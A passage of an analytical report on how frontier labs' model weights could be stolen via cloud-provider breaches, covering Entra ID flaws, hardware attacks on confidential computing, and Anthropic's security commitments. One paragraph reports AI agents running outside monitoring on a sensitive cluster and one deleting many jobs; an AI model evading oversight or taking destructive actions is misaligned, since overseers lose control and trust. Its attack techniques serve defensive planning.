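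Each of those stolen secrets worked only for the organisation it came from, so the SVR needed a new one for every tenant it entered this way. Storm-0558 could reach a vast number of mailboxes with a single key. How much an intruder gains by forging tokens depends heavily on whether the key belongs to a customer or to the provider.

In November 2023 the SVR broke into Microsoft through an old test account that did not require a second factor, an intrusion Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which did not investigate this incident or name the country behind it, says the intruders gained access to highly sensitive corporate email accounts, source code repositories and internal systems. There is no public evidence that they took a signing key that worked for many customers. But the SVR had forged tokens before, and it got inside the company that holds such keys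 two years after Storm-0558 entered the same corporate network. Labs therefore face a realistic possibility of a well-prepared attack on a shared identity provider.

### Repairs and new flaws in 2026

Microsoft has since reduced the role of Actor tokens. Exchange Online and SharePoint Online, the company's document service, no longer accept them, according to *Hacking Every Entra ID Tenant With Actor Tokens*, Mollema's slides for a later talk. He thinks Microsoft's internal services also use them less, but he is less sure because this is hard to judge from outside.

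The slides also describe a worry he had in 2024, before he found the missing tenant check. Microsoft's Exchange service held a credential that was valid in every tenant, so an attacker who broke into that service might have been able to impersonate other customers' users. The recent changes should make this much harder to do with Actor tokens. But any internal service that can act for every customer poses a similar risk, however well the tenant checks work, because the provider has deliberately given it that access.

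Other identity flaws threaten only a tenant in which the attacker already has some access. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the security company Silverfort, describes one in Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities. Microsoft had created an administrator role for managing these identities, which are built from the same kind of record as the identities of ordinary programs. Entra ID did not properly limit the role to agents, so someone with the role could take control of other programs in the tenant, including ones with much greater powers. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it in all its clouds by 9 April.

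About 99% of the tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one highly privileged program for an attacker to take over. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. The new role was not yet widely used, but a frontier lab that gives identities to many agents might well need to assign it to someone.

However, an attacker could use this flaw only with an account that already had the role in the target's tenant, and that account gave no power over other organisations. The flaw could have been serious for one lab, but an attacker would have needed separate access to each of the others. A careful customer could limit the risk by giving the role to very few people and watching for changes in who controlled its important programs.

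In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) disclosed a flaw in Entra ID with a severity score of 10 that could have let an outsider run code on the service. A Microsoft engineer had found the flaw, and the company had fixed it before publishing the notice. The notice initially listed the flaw as exploited, but Microsoft changed this to "No" the next day. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company gave no immediate explanation. Running code inside the identity service would have been a provider-level intrusion, but it is not publicly known whether an attacker could have reached signing keys or other tenants.

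Another flaw followed in September. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-62916* (2026) lists it as an authentication bypass in Entra ID, with a severity score of 9.1 and no known exploitation. The entry doesn't make clear whether the flaw crossed tenants, and the scoring system has no category for flaws that do. A lab therefore needs more than a severity score to judge its risk of being exposed at the same time as other labs.

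Some of the apparent increase in Entra ID flaws may come from better disclosure, so these notices do not necessarily mean that the service has become less secure. The Cyber Safety Review Board found in 2024 that cloud companies did not always publish flaws that customers did not need to fix themselves. Microsoft now publishes some of these flaws for transparency, and says so in the August notice.

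Later in 2026, intruders did exploit a flaw that exposed many tenants. It was in Entra Connect Health, which helps administrators monitor their on-premises sign-in systems. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July, discovered it on 9 November and repaired it on 19 November. The intruders could read administrators' email addresses and basic tenant information, such as names, identification numbers and countries, but could not change anything.

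Netzwoche's *Angreifer lesen Konfigurationsdaten von Microsoft-Kunden aus* (2026) reports that the number of affected organisations is unclear. Okunytė warns in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (2026) that the exposed data increases the risk of phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into revealing passwords or approving a sign-in. An attacker could have used the data to identify which of a lab's administrators to try to deceive, but could not have used it to sign in to the lab's systems.

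## What an intruder inside a cloud provider would still need to take the weights

An intruder who breaks into a cloud provider must still find a copy of a lab's model weights, get it in readable form and move it out, preferably before anyone notices. How hard this is depends on which of the provider's systems the intruder controls, and on whether the lab's own barriers still work when those systems are compromised.

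### Starting from identity or the control plane

An intruder who can forge tokens can pose as any person or program that signs in through the identity provider. If one of them has a role that allows reading the weights, the intruder can read them too. A lab can make this harder by giving very few people permanent permission to read the weights. But the administrators who grant that permission usually sign in through the same identity provider, so an intruder posing as one of them may be able to grant it. The Actor token flaw would have allowed this in almost any Entra ID tenant.

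An intruder with a forged identity may still need access to the lab's network. A storage account can refuse every request from outside certain networks, even if the token looks genuine. The intruder would then have to get onto a machine inside one of those networks or use an administrator's powers to loosen the rule. Loosening it would normally leave a record that the lab could see.

An intruder who controls the control plane can create, alter and delete customers' machines, storage and network connections. Permission to manage a storage account is separate from permission to read the data in it. That separation works well enough against a customer's administrator with a limited role, but less well against an intruder in the control plane, which also holds the records of who has which role and which networks may connect. Such an intruder could presumably get past the checks by editing those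 records, without having to disable the checks themselves. Encryption is the barrier most likely to remain, provided that the intruder can't also use the control plane to grant access to the key.

In the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026), Sara Ann Brackett divides the basic cloud services an AI system runs on into computing, storage, logging and identity, and writes that model weights are only as secure as the weakest of these. This is roughly true of identity, since whoever controls it can usually get into the rest, but it overstates the danger of weaknesses in some of the others. For instance, a flaw in a logging service may help an intruder stay hidden without giving them access to any files.

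### Escaping from one customer's machine

An intruder can also start as an ordinary paying customer and try to break out of a rented virtual machine into the physical server that runs it. The intruder might then be able to read the memory of every other customer's machine on that server. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because a model that is answering requests usually has its weights unencrypted in memory.

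The intruder still has to be on the right server. A lab that trains or serves a frontier model presumably rents whole servers, so no other customer's virtual machine runs on them. Escaping from a virtual machine is therefore a bigger threat on services where many customers share the same chips. The lab may also split a very large model across several servers, and the intruder would then have to reach the others, or the systems that manage them, to get the whole model.

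Some of those services use only containers to separate their customers. A container packages a program with the files it needs but, unlike a virtual machine, shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. Containers start quickly and waste little computing power, but they are easier to break out of than virtual machines.

*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use NVIDIA's AI chips. One step in starting a container ran with full privileges on the server but accepted settings from the container, so a malicious container could take over the server. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a notice about it in July.

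According to Wiz, managed AI services at all the major cloud providers used the toolkit, so a lab that used NVIDIA's chips through such services would have gained little protection by switching from one large cloud to another. Amazon's and Google's own AI chips don't need the toolkit, so a lab that used only those would have avoided the flaw. The Atlantic Council uses this case to show that one flaw can affect customers whichever provider they choose. Brackett also cites research in which separately built cloud services had similar flaws because they relied on the same open-source software. No systematic process exists for checking whether a flaw found in one cloud is also present in the others.

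An intruder using the NVIDIA flaw would have had to take over one server after another, and could have done so only where a container was the sole boundary between customers. So the flaw resembled the Windows monoculture of 2003 more than a stolen signing key. Wiz described no real attack that had used it, but had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before and had shown that comparable escapes exposed customer data at two other services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz recommends adding a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine, and a lab would be unwise to rely on containers alone.

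Isolation can also fail inside a service that customers share. *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard*, by the security company Tenable, describes a flaw in a Microsoft service for searching large collections of data. Customers could share dashboards (pages of charts and search results) with people in other tenants. A dashboard from one tenant could search another tenant's data with the viewer's permissions, and its maker could recover the results. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 December 2025. Microsoft rated it critical and had fixed it by 27 January 2026.

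This flaw was much narrower than its rating might suggest. Someone in the victim's organisation had to open the shared dashboard, and the attacker could then get only the data in that service that the viewer could read. A lab would be unlikely to keep model weights there, though it might keep logs that would help an intruder plan. To use the flaw against three labs, an attacker would have had to trick someone at each of them.

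### Staff and physical access

Disk encryption and the providers' limits on staff access should stop most dishonest employees who act alone. Somebody who can open and tamper with a server while it is running a model is harder to stop. Specialists have found many ways to extract data from hardware they can handle freely, though the work takes expertise, equipment and uninterrupted time. The remaining barriers are mostly guards, cameras, entry logs and watchful colleagues. The provider supplies all of them, so the lab largely has to take them on trust. Engineers developed confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory, partly to reduce the need for that trust.

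A thief in one data center can reach only the labs whose models run there, while someone with a signing key might reach customers everywhere. But one data center may be enough to steal a model, because each one that serves the model needs a complete copy of it. A large data center may hold copies for several labs.

### The barriers OpenAI described

Most labs say little about the defenses an intruder would have to get past to take their weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is unusually detailed. It describes the systems the company used to develop new models, which ran on Azure and used Entra ID for sign-in. It leaves out the systems that serve finished models to customers, which now run on machines from at least five companies.

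OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to control access to sensitive resources. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from several people and expires after a set period unless renewed. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to employees who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and people checked the suggestions.

These rules are a good defence against one dishonest employee or one stolen laptop, but a weaker one against someone who controls Entra ID. The approvers presumably sign in through it, so an intruder who could pose as two of them might be able to approve their own request. OpenAI doesn't say whether an approval needs any proof that Entra ID does not supply. AccessManager also only grants the rights, while Azure enforces them, so an intruder who could change roles directly in Azure wouldn't need to go through AccessManager.

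Expiring access reduces the number of people worth impersonating. If 60 researchers each need the weights for one day a month, a forger can use about two of their identities at any moment, instead of all 60 if access were permanent. The forger needs only one, but has to find out whose access is current, and a wrong guess may set off an alarm.

The third barrier restricts outgoing traffic. OpenAI's research systems could send data only to a short list of approved internet addresses. This barrier depends on the servers and network that Microsoft runs and on the accounts of the administrators who can change the list, but not directly on Microsoft's identity or storage services.

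OpenAI keeps the details of its detection tools secret. Entra ID provides some of the detection by looking for unusual sign-ins, but an intruder with forged tokens never signs in. If they have reliable records to work from, OpenAI's own tools may be more useful against such an intruder, as the State Department's custom detection rule was in 2023.

| Barrier | Relies on Microsoft's identity service | Relies on Microsoft's storage service | Also relies on |
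|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Probably, to identify the approvers | Yes, to enforce the decision | AccessManager |
| Expiring access | Yes, to identify who has access | Yes, to refuse access that has ended | AccessManager |
| Private connection to storage | Yes, for authentication | Yes | Azure's network |
| Restricted outgoing traffic | Indirectly, through administrators' accounts | No | Azure's servers and network |
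| Separate detection | Partly, for sign-in records | Probably, for records of file access | OpenAI's undisclosed tools |

OpenAI keeps a written description of how its systems should be set up, and an automated process restores that set-up, usually several times a day. Several people must approve any change to the description. If an intruder used the control plane to open a new route out, the process might close it within hours, though that can be enough time to take the weights.

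OpenAI said in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that a security firm, SpecterOps, was running simulated attacks against its office, cloud and production systems. It also said it was working with partners on hardware-backed security for its Stargate data centres and on "zero-trust" designs, which check every request even if it comes from inside the network.

The strongest later changes responded to a different concern, the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that an upcoming OpenAI model might be extremely capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI introduced stronger isolation for programs that run code written by its models. It set up network controls so that no single compromised program or supporting service could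 open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent privileges. In August, a significant number of research tasks involving the new model were still on hold, waiting for staff to move them to the stricter set-up.

OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own AI models, but they would also restrict a human intruder who took over one program. They might not restrict an intruder in the provider's underlying servers or network. None of the three statements explains which protections would still work after a break-in at Microsoft or at the other companies that OpenAI now rents from.

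Detection may also have gaps that the lab discovers only by accident. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a company document, describes AI agents that ran outside Anthropic's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because one of the agents deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. A thief who only copied files would not have drawn attention in that way.

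### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. An intruder would need about 4.4 hours to copy the weights at 1 gigabit per second, or 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. If the lab serves a compressed version that uses half a byte per parameter, copying that version would take 1.1 hours or 4.6 days at the same speeds.

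A lab can limit outgoing traffic this tightly because text takes up far less data than weights. Ten megabits per second can carry around 200,000 English words a second, so a site that sends out mostly text could serve many people without coming near the limit. Pictures, video and large files would need more bandwidth. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among its ten protections for weights.

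A limit like this slows a theft, which helps only if somebody notices before the theft is finished. Storm-0558 could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. A thief who went unnoticed for that long could make two complete copies at 10 megabits per second. For a single copy to take more than six weeks, the lab would have to set the limit below about 4.4 megabits per second.

A thief could also take the weights faster by copying them from several sites at once. Suppose a lab serves its model from 20 sites, each with its own limit of 10 megabits per second. Someone with access to all of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and finish in about 22 hours. An intruder in a provider's central systems is much more likely to have such access than a thief who has broken into one site. So the lab needs to watch total traffic across all its sites and providers as well as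 the traffic at each site.

The limit fails if the intruder controls the equipment that enforces it. In a rented data centre, the lab may choose the limit, but the provider runs the network and the hypervisor. An intruder who controls these could exempt some traffic and might falsify the figures the lab uses to check. Moving the limit into the lab's own software doesn't solve this, because whoever controls the underlying server can bypass that software. The lab would need to measure its traffic with equipment the provider doesn't control, which is easier to arrange in its own building.

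Some thefts would bypass the limit. It applies to the machines that serve a model, so it wouldn't stop a request made directly to the storage service. A copy sent to another customer's account in the same cloud may not cross the internet boundary where the lab measures traffic, and the thief could later send it on from an account that has no limit. An employee who carries a drive out of the building doesn't use the network at all. According to rud.is, Anthropic's list includes restrictions on where cloud storage may be located and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved places. These should help against the first two routes, but the cloud companies' systems presumably have to enforce them.

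### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models, promised that models above a certain level of capability would be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal their weights. It covered attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with similar resources. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights".

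In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He started from the claim that a lab's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, so its weights had to be in many of their ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at either company wanted the weights, the company's staff could get virtually unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for the companies that host the model.

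Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised to do. He didn't consider its conduct especially reckless, and he was unsure whether better security at the company would be good for the world.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same standard in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. His public reply didn't address whether a provider could take the weights with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton added privately that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

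Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. For models at that level, he mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought the policy needed to stop most opportunistic thieves, and that theft by a cloud company added little to the risk.

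Most of the argument was then about the word "insider". Karnofsky thought that it naturally included people at other companies who had authorised access, and said that a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, seemed to support him. Habryka thought that it meant Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, so more of them would be inside Anthropic than outside it. But the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights, and Karnofsky said that he had asked around and still wasn't sure why.

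The text supports Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate clause required Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard in a partner's environment. In its explanation of the change, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model doesn't affect the risk much. Karnofsky's best evidence is that the footnote defines insiders by their access without mentioning their employer. Another participant searched RAND's report on protecting weights and found one phrase that seemed to include people other than employees, but nearly all the other passages on insiders mentioned only employees.

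Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy specified the safety and security measures required at each level of capability. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide measures alone.

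Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its existing protections. It drops the detailed list of attackers and the clause on partners' environments, and calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It mentions "employees and other insiders", which suggests that some insiders are not employees, but it doesn't seem to define "insiders".

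Version 3.4 recommends that developers across the industry protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers once AI can automate research on a large scale. But companies that all follow a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, which are also its rivals. If they were part of such a regime, Anthropic could apparently meet the recommendation without protecting its weights from them.

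According to rud.is, the August 2026 report still describes the existing protections as covering corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders. In it, Anthropic also says that no frontier lab, including itself, can yet stop such insiders or states that use newly discovered flaws. The old ambiguity remains, though the company is now more open about the limits of its defences.

### What the dispute means for security

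The questions of whether a Google executive counts as an insider and whether Anthropic broke its promise in 2025 are about wording. They matter when deciding how far to trust a company's voluntary commitments, but the answers don't change how hard the weights are to steal.

Habryka's opening claim, about security, is mostly right for machines that serve a model. A lab can't easily protect readable weights from somebody with full control of the hardware they are on, though it can add its own barriers against an outsider who has got only part of the way into a provider. The claim doesn't hold for every copy of the weights, because a backup encrypted with a key that the provider never has stays safe even if the provider's security is poor.

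Nobody in the discussion produced a test that would settle how easily a provider's staff could take weights from a running machine. One participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro design, which gives employees no means of reading customers' data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in it. This addresses the worry about a single dishonest employee well, but it is less convincing for the whole company, because Amazon designs Nitro and could presumably change it. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorised access would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he wasn't confident.

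Habryka's suspicion that the risk was worse at Microsoft was less well supported. He assumed that selling Claude through Foundry put its weights in many Microsoft data centres, but Anthropic stated in its documentation at the time that those models ran on its own infrastructure. His suspicion would matter more if Anthropic put Claude's weights on the machines it has contracted to rent from Microsoft.

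Karnofsky has the better argument on motive. Habryka himself gave only about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. A company that was caught would face prosecution and commercial damage.

But those deterrents don't apply to an outsider who breaks into a provider or recruits its staff. A foreign intelligence service has no cloud customers to lose, and if it gained the same access to the machines as the executives in Habryka's scenario, only the same technical barriers would stand in its way. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously. Its August report lists the growing number of computing providers, and what rud.is calls their "uneven security maturity", among the reasons weights are becoming harder to protect. Each new provider that holds a readable copy gives such an outsider another target, and the least secure of them may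 also hold another lab's weights.

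## Technical measures that limit what a provider breach exposes

A lab that rents its machines can still withhold something an intruder at the provider would need, such as the key that decrypts the weights, or keep the weights out of most of the data centers it rents. Both are harder for a model in use than for most other secrets, because the lab has to put the weights on connected machines and decrypt them there to run the model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts this with a cryptocurrency wallet, which its owner can keep offline.

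OpenAI proposed six measures: security hardware for AI chips, stronger isolation of networks and tenants, better-guarded data centres, audits designed for AI, AI tools for defenders, and overlapping controls backed by research. It wanted AI chips to have their own identities, so that a lab could encrypt model weights that only particular chips could decrypt. It also wanted to keep the weights from unauthorised cloud engineers and technicians, and from anyone who stole their credentials or recruited the staff themselves. OpenAI called the hardware "nascent" and noted that similar features on ordinary processors had contained flaws.

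### How a lab can serve a model from protected memory

The hardware OpenAI had in mind is a form of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which software is running. Even someone who controls the hypervisor should see only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab could serve a model this way:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted files with the cloud provider.
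2. A rented server starts a small program in an enclave, a protected area of its memory. The hardware measures the program as it loads and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation.
3. The program sends the attestation to a key service, along with a temporary public key that it has just created.
4. The key service checks the signature and confirms that the lab has approved this program. It then encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the program can read the reply.
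5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and loads them onto the AI chip, which needs protected memory of its own.

The lab has to be sure that the approved program does nothing with the weights except run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the lab and the provider both inspect the source code, and that each compile it separately to confirm that the running version matches the code they inspected. The lab also has to withdraw approval of old versions promptly, or the key service will keep sending the key to a program with a known flaw.

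Who can get the key depends on where the key service runs. The provider's own service is the most convenient, but it gives the provider access to the key, along with anyone who takes over the lab's administrator account and edits the access rules. Running the service on a machine that the lab controls elsewhere removes both problems, but the lab has to build it well and connect to it over an outside network. The lab can also run the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is the hardest option to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

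Anthropic's companion article, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, outlined the company's own version. Only a small loader, running in a separate virtual machine, would be able to read the weights. It would accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed, while the rest of the serving software could change often without putting the weights at risk. But not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and methods for sharing encrypted memory with those chips were not well established. In the meantime, Anthropic would rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. This interim version would help against an intruder with a forged identity but not against one who controlled the hypervisor.

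### What labs and clouds had deployed by 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of confidential computing. In May 2025, Google announced a version for groups of machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. The AI company Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which serves models from a confidential virtual machine. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that an Intel service checks the attestation, so customers don't have to rely on the cloud operator to verify it.

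Other companies have built systems mainly to keep users' conversations private. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open design, lists Apple, Google and Anthropic among the companies that have worked on this. It says that outsiders can't easily verify Google's system because the code is closed, and that Anthropic had published only a high-level overview. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have announced that it serves its main models from protected memory. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a 70% chance that both will launch private services of this kind by mid-2027, and argues that the same protection would cover the weights.

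Slower performance is no longer a good reason to delay using confidential computing, at least on Nvidia's chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with and without this protection on a server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured serving lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput. Standard software lost 30% to 40%, largely because it sent the chip many small commands, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test, bundling all of a step's commands cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Training lost 10% to 13% because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another.

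The test covered one server, so it didn't measure how much computing would be lost when a model runs across several. If Anthropic lost even 3% of the computing it has agreed to buy from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, it would lose about $8 billion worth over the life of the contracts. Much of that computing uses Amazon's and Google's own AI chips, and protecting the copies of a model on Nvidia's chips would not protect the copies on the others.

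### Attacks on protected memory

Three attacks published in 2025 exploited the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result. Someone who can watch the encrypted traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they are. Chip makers accepted this weakness because they wanted to protect a terabyte of memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied the result with each write, but it protected only 512 megabytes.

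All three attacks used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, only read the memory traffic. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, silently redirected protected addresses to memory the attacker controlled. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices at between $50 and $1,000. WireTap and Battering RAM both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap defeated Intel's SGX protection, and Battering RAM defeated both SGX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025).

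The WireTap team then extended its method to DDR5, the newer type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000; earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The team also needed control of the server's operating system to steer the data it wanted into the memory it was watching. The attack worked on recent Intel Xeon processors and on AMD's Zen 5 generation.

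In the most damaging result, Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret that an up-to-date Intel machine uses to certify its enclaves, which let them produce valid attestations for software running without protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so a workload could pass Nvidia's check while running unprotected.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, though it said an optional integrity check on newer Xeons gives some protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It advised customers to understand who physically guards the machines they trust. According to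 Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

These replies are reasonable for a lab that mainly fears remote intruders. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack because somebody has to install the device. But the replies don't help with dishonest staff or infiltrators, who are central to the dispute over Anthropic's commitments. The attacks are good evidence that skilled people with free access to a server could defeat its protection cheaply. Instead of reading terabytes of weights through the device, they might be able to get the key with a forged attestation.

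*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another flaw, which an attacker can exploit with an interposer for DDR5 servers that takes minutes to install. The interposer makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The attack affected Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines, and on Intel's it could also forge attestations. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the attacker must also control the server.

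The software attacks of 2026 matter more for a provider breach, because a remote intruder could use them. *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could stop an AMD server from properly setting up the table that records who owns each page of memory. The hypervisor could then read a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* used traces left in an AMD processor's cache to recover data from protected machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their attestation keys. This technology is mainly meant to resist a hostile hypervisor, so a lab can't treat an enclave on these processors as a complete barrier.

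A genuine attestation can also mislead a client. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. It reports that a client could verify a legitimate server but send its data to a compromised one. None of seven methods for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. A lab's key service therefore has to establish which machine it is connected to as well as which program is running.

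### The shared weakness moves to the chip

With confidential computing, a lab depends less on its cloud provider and more on chipmakers, of which there are even fewer. Labs on Amazon, Google and Microsoft may all use protected machines built on the same Intel or AMD design, often with Nvidia's AI chips attached. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by He, Yang and colleagues, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders may be slow to find its flaws.

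A flaw that lets a hypervisor read protected memory resembles the Windows monoculture of 2003, because an intruder has to exploit each server in turn. Forged attestations are more like the stolen signing key of 2023, because a thief with the secret from one Intel machine could forge them on any other computer, and they would seem to come from an enclave on the original machine. A key service that trusted every genuine Intel processor might then send the weights' key to a computer in the thief's home, though the thief would still need the encrypted weights.

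A lab can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from processors on its own list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checking that machines are in secure clouds. But the lab still has to trust its provider to say which processors are in which building.

Protected memory is worth having even if it is imperfect. Suppose three labs share a provider that has a 1% yearly chance of a serious intrusion, and the intruder can defeat protected memory one time in ten. If the labs' protections share the same flaw and fail together, the yearly chance that all three labs lose their weights is 0.1%. That is a hundred times the chance if the protections failed independently, but a tenth of the chance without protected memory.

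Using different makers' products helps if an intruder has to defeat all of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping the most capable states, calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between sites. Spreading copies over different clouds makes theft easier, because the thief can choose the weakest cloud. In principle, a lab could require separate proofs from an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip before releasing a key. But the draft notes that protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the processor's enclave, so the two checks are not yet independent.

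### Keys that the lab holds

Without using confidential computing, a lab can also encrypt its weights before uploading them and keep the key on a system that the provider doesn't run. A thief with a forged token can then download the files but not read them. This is safer than keeping the key in the provider's key service, even if the lab controls it there. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, whoever runs a key service protected only by software rules is technically able to use the key.

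The protection is much weaker once the model is running. Methods for computing on encrypted data are too slow for large models, so each server needs the key before it can answer requests. The readable weights are then in memory on the provider's hardware. Someone who controls the hypervisor can copy them without the key, and someone with access to the control plane might be able to duplicate or reconfigure the running machine. Lab-held keys therefore protect backups, retired models and weights stored between training runs, but not the copies that serve customers.

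The lab's key service logs a request each time a server loads the model, which gives the lab a record that an intruder at the provider can't alter. If the service releases the key 510 times in a week when the lab started only 500 servers, the lab should investigate the ten extra releases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. That could work for a model with a few dozen internal users, but a public service starts and restarts servers all the time, so its key service would need to stay online.

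The lab also becomes dependent on the key service, because no server can load the model while that service is down. Splitting the key into shares, as described earlier, would reduce this risk. Losing the key permanently could be as bad for the lab as losing the files.

A thief may keep encrypted weights, hoping to get the key later. The lab can withdraw a key from its own servers, but this doesn't affect any copy the thief already has. But AI models go out of date quickly, so weights that stay unreadable for several years will probably be worth much less by the time anyone can decrypt them.

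### A separate identity system for the weights

A lab gains little from holding its own encryption key if the key service accepts the same sign-ins as the lab's other systems. An intruder who can forge Entra ID tokens could pose as an engineer and request the key. The lab could instead run a small identity system used only for the weights, with separate signing keys and administrators, and physical security devices for the few people who need access.

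Such a system would have blocked the most direct route from either of the Microsoft failures described earlier to a lab's weights. It would have rejected any request signed with the key stolen in 2023. An attacker who used the Actor token flaw to become a Global Administrator in the lab's tenant could not have approved the release of a weights key, but could still have read email, changed cloud settings and looked for running machines that already held the weights.

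The separate system has to guard something that the provider can't override. If it only controls who can sign in to a cloud account, an intruder in the provider's access system can bypass it. Guarding the decryption key avoids this problem for stored copies. The SL5 draft also requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on weights, enforced by splitting a secret between them or through an approval process. With a split secret, an intruder who can impersonate both people still can't approve anything. The same intruder might be able to approve requests in OpenAI's AccessManager if both approvers sign in through Entra ID.

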